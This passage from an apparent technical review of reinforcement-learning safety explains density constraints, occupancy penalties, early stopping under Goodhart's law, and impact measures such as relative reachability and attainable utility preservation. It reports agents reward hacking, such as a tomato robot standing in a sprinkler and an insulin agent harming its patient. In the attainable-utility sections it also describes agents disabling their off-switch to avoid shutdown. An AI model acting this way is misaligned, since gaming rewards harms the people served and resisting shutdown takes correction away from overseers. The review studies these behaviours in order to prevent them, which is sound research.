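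Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could also add a detector to the training objective, to remove the unwanted behaviour instead of only flagging it. They warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to policies that learn to evade it.

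## Constraining or penalising the density in training

To remove a side effect and not just detect it, a designer has to let the density influence what the agent learns. One method limits how often the agent may visit certain states. Another penalises the agent when its density moves away from that of a trusted policy. Both leave the learning algorithm unchanged and repeatedly adjust the reward based on the agent's current density.

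### Limits on the density

*Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives every state a floor and a ceiling:

maximise the return, subject to d_min(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ d_max(s) for every state s

A ceiling of 0 on all states with a broken vase forbids breaking it. Standard algorithms can't take such limits directly, because they only maximise sums of rewards. The paper therefore gives each limit a *Lagrange multiplier*, a non-negative number that works like a price. If σ₊(s) is the price for exceeding the ceiling and σ₋(s) the price for falling below the floor, the objective becomes

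return + Σ σ₊(s) (d_max(s) − d(s)) + Σ σ₋(s) (d(s) − d_min(s))

The return is itself a sum of densities multiplied by rewards, so the terms containing d(s) combine into a return for a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s)

Learning algorithms usually use a *Q function*, which gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The paper proves that choosing a density within the limits and optimising a Q function for r′ are dual problems. With the right Lagrange multipliers, both problems have the same optimal policy.

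Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so the algorithm searches for them:

1. Set all prices to 0.
2. Train a policy on the current r′ with any standard method.
3. Run the policy and estimate its density.
4. Replace σ₊ with max(0, σ₊ + α(d − d_max)) and σ₋ with max(0, σ₋ + α(d_min − d)), where α is a step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the density is within all limits and every limit with room to spare has a price of 0.

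The delivery robot earns 1 for a trip through the hospital ward and 0.8 for a trip around it, and at most 30% of its trips may go through the ward. This example sets α to 0.1 and counts trips instead of discounted time. In the first round, the penalty for each trip through the ward is 0, so every trip goes through it. This exceeds the limit by 0.7 and raises the penalty to 0.07. The next two rounds raise it to 0.14 and 0.21. A trip through the ward is then worth only 0.79, so the robot goes around it, and the penalty falls to 0.18. After that, the penalty hovers around 0.2, where both routes are equally good.

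For the first three rounds, the robot made every trip past the sleeping patients. The paper's algorithm doesn't guarantee that the limits hold during training, and its experiments had occasional violations in the early iterations. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but not in a working hospital.

As in the earlier example with changing rewards, the best policy keeps switching between the two routes near the final penalty. The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves enough to have a single best density. The ordinary return is linear, so the designer must add a curved term. If each round of training then comes within ε of the best policy for its penalties, the final penalties are off by at most a constant times √ε.

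*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* proves that the best penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) for a limit is zero if the limit is met with slack, and that the weight grows without bound if no policy can meet the limit. A final weight of 0.2 therefore means that the last permitted ward trip added about 0.2 to the robot's reward. A weight that keeps rising suggests that the limits are impossible to meet.

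In the main experiment of *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, electric vehicles drove across a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. They had to keep enough charge without crowding any station, which was difficult because longer charging fills the stations. The paper's method limited state density, while the comparison methods limited expected costs, using thresholds converted from the density limits. All the methods kept the vehicles charged, but only the density method kept the stations below their limits, and it also earned the highest reward. It also did best at limiting how often a motor ran hot and at spraying five parts of a field with different amounts of pesticide. The results are averages over ten trials.

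A designer can limit visits to a single state by assigning a cost of 1 to each visit and capping the total. Limiting every state this way would require a separate cost and value function for each, so density limits become useful when there are very many states to limit. For example, a designer might cap every state's density at, say, twice its density under a trusted policy. That would protect a vase nobody had listed, but it would also forbid visits to harmless states that the trusted policy never reaches.

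### Safety, frequency and fairness

Zhang and colleagues minimise the total density of unwanted states for safety, and the difference between two densities for fairness. For a frequency requirement, they minimise |d(S) − c|, where d(S) is the total density of the chosen states and c is the share of time the agent should spend in them.

Their algorithm chooses among correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by ignoring its recommended action. It holds the Q functions fixed and uses linear programming to find the occupancy measure that best meets the requirement. It then estimates new Q functions for the resulting policy and repeats these two steps.

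In seven of nine tasks, this method left the agents with the least incentive to deviate. It was less reliable at meeting the density requirements. It balanced the agents' trips almost perfectly in a foraging game, but in the gambling game, two games that should have been equally common differed by 33 percentage points. In all three test games, it missed the target frequency of 10% by between 3.6 and 8.7 points. The gambling result is surprising because every bet in that game is fair, which makes every policy an equilibrium. Errors in the estimated Q functions probably made the program reject policies that would have met the requirement.

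### A penalty for leaving the trusted density

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose a proxy reward, without naming any states in advance. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. They call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

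This definition leads to a guarantee. Let P be the agent's improvement over the trusted policy in proxy reward, and T its improvement in true reward. Both are in units of the reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. Then

T ≥ (1/r) (P − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² is the divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the trusted policy's. To see why, split the proxy into r times the true reward and an unrelated part of size √(1 − r²). The agent can profit from the unrelated part only by shifting its density, and a shift of size χ² can raise that part's average by at most √χ² standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing.

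The training objective follows from the bound:

maximise J − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J is the proxy return and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the trusted policy. In the earlier example with two equally long routes, the trusted policy broke the vase in 1 run out of 100, and χ² was about 89 for route A and 0.009 for route B. With the task reward's standard deviation of 0.39 and r = 0.8, the penalty is about 2.2 for route A and 0.02 for route B. Since the normalised return can't exceed 1, no shortcut could make up for the penalty on route A. The objective therefore protects the vase even though nobody mentioned it, provided that the state records the vase's condition.

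It is more common, especially with language models, to penalise the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail in a simulation of insulin dosing, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

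They prefer χ² to the KL divergence because χ² is more sensitive to behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy.

Training alternates between two steps. A classifier estimates w(s,a), the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the trusted policy's. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, then improves the policy on the reward

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/√χ²) w(s,a)

where R is the proxy. An agent that always took route A would have w = 100 whenever the vase was broken and would lose about 2.5 per step. This subtraction plays the same role as the price σ₊, except that it comes from a comparison with the trusted policy instead of a limit on each state. Laidlaw and colleagues call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO.

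### Results in five environments

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
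| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this and beat the action penalty in all four environments where they differ, by a large margin for insulin and a small one for traffic. Occupancy penalties based on states alone were less consistent. In traffic, the χ² version scored −2.18, much worse than the action penalty, but in the pandemic simulation a KL version had the best result of any penalty, −10.24.

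These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy can't do. But their results were less sensitive to the weight with occupancy penalties than with action penalties, so a rough guess at the weight might be good enough.

### From reward hacking to side effects

Side effects fit this framework if we define the true reward as the task reward minus c for every step with a broken vase. In the two-route example, the correlation r between the task reward and the true reward is 0.97 for c = 1 and 0.37 for c = 10. The trusted policy breaks so few vases that even a considerable c hardly lowers the correlation. But because r depends on c, a designer can't know r, and so can't set the penalty weight, without knowing how bad the unlisted damage would be.

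The experiments are less directly relevant, because the insulin and tomato tests show failures at the task itself. The insulin agent harmed its patient, and the tomato robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The pandemic simulation comes closest to a side effect, because its proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdown decisions. There the occupancy penalty prevented the collapse but achieved only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

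None of the five environments contains an object, such as a vase in a corner, that the agent could break while still doing the task well. The results are good evidence that an occupancy penalty stops an agent from drifting into a completely different way of behaving. I expect it to work for most side effects that take up a lot of the agent's time too, but these experiments didn't measure that.

### Preparing for the worst reward

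ORPO trains against a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds intractable, but the worst reward has an exact formula. In the notation above, their guarantee is

T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and P = 0.9, this formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. The guarantee is stronger because subtracting P² inside the square root leaves out the density shift that an agent can't avoid when it raises the proxy reward.

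If the agent visits a state that the trusted policy never visits, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore left such runs out of their worst-case scores and reported the density of those states separately. Training the classifier for longer, as they did, was enough by itself to reduce the time that ORPO agents spent in those states.

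A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic simulation. The worst reward is then a short list of weights, and the designer can see from it which features the policy might sacrifice.

The general max-min method had the best worst-case return in their tests, and its true reward was competitive with ORPO's. The first result is unsurprising, since the method optimises worst-case return. In a more informative test, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The general method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

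Liu, Sun and Zheng also scored the policies on rewards containing features that were absent from training, the test that most resembles an unlisted side effect. The general method's scores fell only a little, but the version with known features got worse. Telling the algorithm which features matter therefore seems to help only if the list is complete, which it usually isn't for side effects.

### When no penalty weight is right

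A density penalty can also block good changes. Suppose route A had no vase and was just a better corridor that the trusted policy used once in 100 runs. Its χ² would still be 89 and its penalty still 2.2. The P² term in the max-min formula barely helps, because the largest possible proxy gain in this example is 0.48 standard deviations, which lowers χ² by only 0.23.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tests how often this matters. In each of four gridworlds, the researchers trained a cautious policy in a safe version of the environment, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty weight λ would give the good policy a higher score than both of the others, where

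score = observed return − λ × (divergence from the cautious policy)

The weight has to be large enough that the good policy scores higher than the hack, but small enough that it still scores higher than the cautious policy. When the hack has the higher observed return, such a weight exists only if the good policy gains more observed return per unit of divergence than the hack. Suppose the cautious policy earns 5, the good policy earns 8 at a divergence of 3, and the hack earns 20 at a divergence of 4. The good policy beats the hack only at weights above 12, but it loses to the cautious policy at any weight above 1, so no weight works. If the hack's divergence were 20, any weight between about 0.71 and 1 would work.

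The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The policies were random in one of two ways: softmax policies chose actions with higher estimated value more often, and ε-greedy policies acted at random 5% of the time.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
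| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked. A switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond is worth only 1, so the hack probably gains far more per unit of divergence than the intended behaviour. The test behind the percentages was easier than real use in one respect, because each run could have its own weight, whereas a designer has to choose one before training.

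The test compares only three policies, though. An agent trained with the penalty might find a fourth that is safe and still better than the cautious one. Laidlaw and colleagues' agent found such a policy in their version of the tomato environment, where it improved on its trusted policy by more than half. So although the test shows that a density penalty often rules out the best behaviour, the penalty may still allow some improvement.

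Laidlaw and colleagues prove that improvement is hard to guarantee in general, and rely on a check the designer can make. If the estimated lower bound on T is above zero, the true reward has gone up. Otherwise, the designer can keep the trusted policy. They also point out that a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume that the trusted policy is good enough to fall back on and that the designer knows r approximately.

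*Modification-Considering Value Learning* proposes a method that doesn't need a trusted policy. To check a new experience, the program simulates further training with and without it, scores the two resulting policies using what the agent has learned about rewards so far, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In seven test tasks, this prevented reward hacking and did about as well as training on the true reward. But it would probably miss an ordinary side effect, such as breaking a vase that the reward ignores. To save time, the program checks an experience only if its reward is surprising, and the reward for breaking the vase wouldn't be. Even if the program did check, the score would be the same whether or not the vase was broken.

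*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human preferences to learn a correction to the designer's proxy reward. People compare runs of an agent trained on the proxy with runs of a reference policy and say which they prefer. Training keeps the correction close to zero when the proxy already ranks a pair as people do, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the run they rejected. The reference policy is used only for comparison, so it can be mediocre without limiting the agent's performance.

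This method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and performed as well as or better than the alternatives on reward-hacking benchmarks. Those experiments used a formula to generate preferences from the true reward. A person comparing two runs would also have to notice side effects such as the broken vase.

### Goodhart's law and when to stop

Another approach is to use the proxy reward unchanged but stop training early. The reason is *Goodhart's law*, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small environments with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Random rewards are unlike the ones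 designers write, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in real tasks, but it shows that the effect can occur without a specially built example.

Their explanation uses the polytope of achievable occupancy measures, in which every reward function is a direction. A point that starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest will travel straight along the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. Until then, the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. At the face, the point has to turn and slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

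Suppose the proxy points east and the true reward points 60° north of east. Each unit of movement east raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. If the point then hits a face that forces it southeast, each unit of movement still raises the proxy by 0.71 but lowers the true reward by 0.26, because the direction of travel is now 105° away from the true reward. If the face leads northeast instead, both rewards keep rising.

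The designer sees only the proxy and can't tell these cases apart. But if the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, training should stop once the direction of travel is more than 90° − θ from the proxy, because some possible true reward is then falling. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the direction of travel only turns further from the proxy, so this is the latest point at which stopping is certain to be safe.

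In the example, θ is 60°, so training stops when the path turns by more than 30°. That happens at the face in both cases, including the one where the true reward would have kept rising. A blog post on the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that the method can lose a lot of reward and that the angles take a lot of computation. It recommends early stopping mainly where avoiding a decline matters much more than performance.

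Side effects that gain the agent very little reward may be such a case. If the route through the vase is a hundredth of a step faster, switching to it changes the density a lot but adds almost no reward, so the direction of the change is nearly at right angles to the proxy. The rule would stop training before the agent made that switch. But the agent would keep whatever mixture of routes it had by then, so it might still break the vase in some runs.

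A commenter on the post objected that Goodhart's law isn't about proxies that are slightly wrong everywhere. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the proxy no longer resembled the goal. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those nobody visits at first. Two rewards can therefore be far apart by this measure even if they seem close in everyday behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation instead counts only what the trusted policy visits. This makes it easier to estimate from data, but it is also why their method has to keep the agent close to that policy.

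Another reader expected the rule to stop training almost immediately. If the proxy rewards the video-game character Mario for moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit. If the true reward were for falling into pits, it would start to decline as soon as the agent learned to jump. A third commenter answered that a bound on the angle excludes such perverse rewards, but had a low opinion of the existing ways to find that bound. The post suggests alternating between training and collecting more information about the true reward, so that training can continue as the uncertainty shrinks.

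## Impact measures based on what stays attainable

In the earlier example, a penalty on the density can't distinguish between the fire door that opens from both sides and the one that locks behind the robot. Other impact measures can, because they depend on what the agent could still do from the state it has reached.

### The densities that are still available

Suppose a building has two rooms. The robot starts in room 1, its task is in room 2, and walking through the door takes one step. It can stay in either room indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, a robot in room 2 can go straight back and spend 0.9 of its remaining discounted time in room 1, provided the door opens. If the door has locked, room 1 has a density of 0 under every policy.

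The best return attainable from a state depends on the set of densities available there. For a reward function r that depends only on the state,

V(s) = 1/(1 − γ) × max Σ d(s′) r(s′)

where the maximum is over every density d that the agent can still produce from s. This is the earlier formula for the return with a maximum in front and the factor 1 − γ divided out. A density comparison uses only the density of the policy that the agent follows. An attainability measure uses the maximum, usually for many reward functions, and compares it with the maximum from a baseline state. When the door locks, the agent's own density stays the same, but the set of available densities shrinks.

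The opposite happens if the hospital delivery robot makes every trip through the ward. Its density there is far above the 30% limit, but after each trip it can still reach every room by every route, so a measure of lost options detects no problem. Densities are therefore better suited to requirements about how often something happens, while attainability measures suit damage that closes off possibilities.

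### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], over all policies

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the agent can stay in y once it arrives, R(x; y) is also the largest density that any policy can give to y. In the two-room building, the values are as follows.

| Goal | From room 1 | From room 2, door opens | From room 2, door locked |
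|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A simple penalty is *unreachability*, or 1 − R(current state; baseline state). If the baseline is a robot that stays in room 1, the penalty for moving to room 2 is 0.1 when the door opens and 1 when it locks. However, the penalty is 1 after any irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred without increasing the penalty.

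*Relative reachability* averages the loss over all states instead:

RR = 1/|S| × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0), summed over all states s

|S| is the number of states. Moving to room 2 makes room 1 harder to reach and room 2 easier, but only the loss counts. The penalty is therefore 0.1/2 = 0.05 with the ordinary door and 1/2 = 0.5 with the locking one.

This measure distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but less well than we might hope. Suppose a room contains ten vases, the robot can break any of them but repair none, and we ignore discounting and the robot's position. Each state is then one combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking the first vase makes half of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. The average gives all combinations equal weight, but an owner wouldn't count the damage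 that way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the reachability of states with the return attainable under a set of *auxiliary* reward functions. These needn't include the reward that the designer really wants. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will also stay able to pursue the right one. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, and its penalty for action a in state s is

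PENALTY = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary reward functions

Qᵢ is the best return attainable under auxiliary reward i after the given action, and "nothing" is the action of staying put. The agent then trains on

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY/SCALE, with SCALE = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose that in the two-room building, one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step in room 1 and the other gives 1 for each step in room 2. The robot is in room 1 and is choosing whether to go through the door.

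| Auxiliary reward | Q for staying | Q for going, door opens | Q for going, door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

The penalty is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 if the door opens and 9 + 0.9 = 9.9 if it locks. Dividing by SCALE, which is 18.1, gives 0.10 and 0.55. With λ = 0.67, the robot's reward for that step falls by 0.07 or 0.37. If the building had one door of each kind, the robot would choose the one that opens from both sides.

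AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent expects its designers to switch it off unless it disables the off-switch. Disabling the switch raises its attainable return for almost every reward function, since an agent that is off can achieve nothing. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. The drawback is that AUP also penalises harmless improvements, such as unlocking a door that somebody locked by mistake.

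Even the full penalty can miss the agent disabling its off-switch if the penalty is computed only one step ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now gives Q = 250. Doing nothing now gives Q = 249, because an agent maximising this reward would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of about 250. To correct this, Turner and colleagues compare the attainable returns after several simulated steps of inaction, the same remedy as for the delayed effects discussed earlier.

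### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which Krakovna and other researchers published in 2020, starts from a reason for caring about side effects: the agent may get another task in the same place. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for remaining able to do it:

extra reward = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), summed over possible future tasks i

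F(i) is the probability of task i. Each task is to reach one particular state, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then, and β sets the importance of future tasks.

If the two rooms are equally likely goals, a robot that finishes in room 2 has a sum of (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 with the ordinary door and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 with the locking one.

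This version gives the agent an incentive to interfere, as in the sushi restaurant described earlier. One future task needs the sushi present and another needs it gone, and taking the dish off the belt leaves both tasks possible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows that, with γ = 0.9, the agent gets more reward by interfering when the task that needs the sushi is more than a tenth as likely as the other.

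The remedy is to ignore future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. An imaginary second agent follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. The real agent earns credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. In a deterministic environment, this replaces Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of the two agents' values. If the baseline robot stays in room 1, the sum for a robot in room 2 is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.90 with the ordinary door and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 with the locking door. A robot that stays in room 1 gets 0.95, so the losses are 0.05 and 0.5, the same as the relative reachability penalties from before.

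The paper proves that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere, but leaves open whether the same holds when transitions are random. The baseline runs from the start of the episode, so it can also bring back the offsetting problem discussed earlier.

### Tests in gridworlds, 2018–2020

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on small grids for 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs per penalty. The box test described earlier shows why unreachability is too crude. The quick push into the corner and the slower sideways push both make the exact starting state unreachable, because even if the agent pushes the box back after the sideways push, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore received the same unreachability penalty, and the agent pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility gave near-perfect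 results. These results somewhat favour the penalties, because the researchers chose each penalty weight using a performance score that the agent couldn't see.

Turner and colleagues built five tests in 2019. An agent failed if it pushed a crate into a corner (Options), bumped into a person (Damage), disabled its off-switch (Correction), rescued a vase and then put it back in danger (Offset), or blocked a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). AUP used 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave each state a random number between 0 and 1.

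| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, simulating inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed the Correction test because it ignored gains in reachability, and the Offset test because its baseline differed from AUP's. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the table doesn't show that attainable utility itself is better than reachability.

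More surprisingly, random reward functions worked, and five were enough in the Options test. Many random functions give high reward in states where the crate is elsewhere, so a crate stuck in a corner lowers the return attainable under them. If returns under different rewards were unrelated, the designers would need an enormous number of auxiliary rewards before one happened to protect the crate.

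In a harder puzzle from the 2020 future-tasks experiments, an agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so the task always requires irreversible steps. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode, except in the sushi test, where it shows interference. The future-task agents used a baseline.

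| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start stops discouraging side effects once the task requires an irreversible step, because the agent has then already lost that reward. The exact future-task reward avoided every side effect but required too much computation for the largest puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle and still avoided about two-thirds of the side effects. Without a baseline, the agent using the exact reward interfered with the sushi every time, and the agent using the network did so in most episodes.

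### SafeLife with one auxiliary reward

Gridworlds of this kind have dozens of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved AUP to SafeLife, whose levels have billions. A reward function that assigns an independent random number to every state would be impossible to learn there, so they generated one differently:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps.
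2. A neural network learned to compress each screen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q function for that reward.
4. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody told the agent that the green patterns mattered. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm (PPO) with no penalty. Each agent trained on sets of eight levels and was tested on the same levels.

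| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy static levels | higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns, easy static levels | about equal | about 75% |
| Creating patterns, static levels with more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Creating patterns, levels with random growth | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

A simpler method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start. Agents trained this way caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on two of the static tasks, but they also earned less reward. On the levels with random growth, they usually wandered without earning anything. AUP's advantage on these levels matters because ordinary environments also change on their own.

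The extra reward is harder to explain. Adding a penalty can't produce a policy that earns more reward than the best one, but these agents hadn't found the best policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to guide the agents' learning.

Other results suggest the method is less predictable. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the opposite of what happened in the small gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't say why. A random projection of the screen, with no learned compression, gave little benefit on most tasks but cut side effects by 48% on the levels with random growth. The agent became more cautious with a maximum weight of 0.5 and stopped moving with larger weights.

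They also prove that AUP can't penalise easily reversible changes by much. If the agent can always get from one state to another within k steps, and back within k steps, the attainable returns of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97, the value in the SafeLife experiments, this limit is 1 for k = 1 and about 8.8 for k = 10, while the largest possible difference is about 33. An agent can therefore move a crate and put it back with little penalty.

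### Paying only for the final difference

Some temporary changes are necessary, such as taking a vase off a shelf to clean behind it. In *All’s Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) study *distance-impact penalties*, which use a distance between states instead of attainable returns. They prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The penalties work with learning algorithms that have no model of the environment, and in gridworld tests they prevented side effects while letting the agent finish its task.

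Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact measures, describe a penalty with this property. At each step, the agent pays

γ × (distance from the baseline after the step) − (distance before the step)

Suppose a robot takes the vase down on its first step, cleans on the second and puts the vase back on the third. The distance goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1 and returns to 0. With γ = 0.9, the penalties for the three steps are 0.9, −0.1 and −1. After discounting, they add up to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0, so the detour adds no net penalty. If the robot leaves the vase on the floor, the total after three steps is 0.9³, or about 0.73. In general, the intermediate distances cancel and leave γᵀ times the final distance, where T is the number of steps.

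The same cancellation limits the method, because in a long episode γᵀ is close to zero and so is the penalty. An agent that never finishes receives no penalty in the long run, however much it has changed its environment. The result also depends on a sensible distance. The blog post *Worrying about the Vase* points out that a symmetric distance gives the same penalty for breaking a vase as for preventing someone else from breaking it.

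### When the true objective comes later

The methods above rest on the plausible idea that an agent with an imperfect reward should keep its options open until somebody corrects it. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model this as a game and prove what the agent should do.

The agent doesn't know the true reward function, only a probability distribution over the candidates. At each step, a person reveals the true one with probability p. From then on, the agent simply maximises it, so the open question is how to behave before that. The proof shows that the agent should maximise

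R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average best return attainable from s)

with discount factor (1 − p)γ. Both averages are over the candidate reward functions. The formula follows from splitting the agent's return at the moment of the revelation. Before it, the agent collects the average reward, since it can't know which candidate is right. After it, the agent collects the best return still attainable for whichever candidate turns out to be true.

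In the two-room building, suppose the true reward is equally likely to be 1 per step in room 1 or 1 per step in room 2. The average reward is then 0.5 in both rooms. The average best return is 9.5 in room 1 and in room 2 with an ordinary door, but 5 in room 2 with a locked door. For p = 0.1, R′ is 1.40 in the first two cases and 0.95 in the third. If the door to room 2 locks, the robot should therefore stay out until it knows which reward is the true one.

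One can rewrite R′ as the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss of attainable return compared with a baseline policy. This closely resembles AUP, and it ties the penalty weight to how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. If the designer expects to do so after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11. But the paper acknowledges that its proof doesn't show that AUP itself solves the game. The solution rewards gains in ability, whereas AUP penalises them.

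That difference matters for safety because an agent that values its own future ability might prevent people from correcting it. The game rules this out by assuming that the person's message always arrives.

In an experiment on two of the earlier gridworlds, the researchers revealed the true objective at step 10 and compared AUP with an agent without a penalty. They drew 1,000 random objectives for each grid. AUP did better on 78% of them in Options but on only 49% in Damage. It did much better when the objective was the one a designer would want, to reach the goal without the side effect, and only slightly worse when that objective was reversed.

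### Objections and replies

The most serious doubt is whether random auxiliary rewards would work outside gridworlds. Every state in a gridworld describes something visible, such as the position of a crate. A full physical description of a room consists mostly of air molecules, so a random reward function over such states would mostly depend on how the air moves. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example in which an AI detects that its actions have slightly shifted the Earth's balance, which will change the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

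A coarser state description leaves out the air molecules, but someone has to decide what to keep. Turner and colleagues suggest in *Conservative Agency* that designers could first train an agent to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, then reuse the learned Q functions as auxiliary rewards. The agent would become cautious about vases, floors and machines without a separate penalty for each accident. This seems workable, but it protects only what the auxiliary tasks involve.

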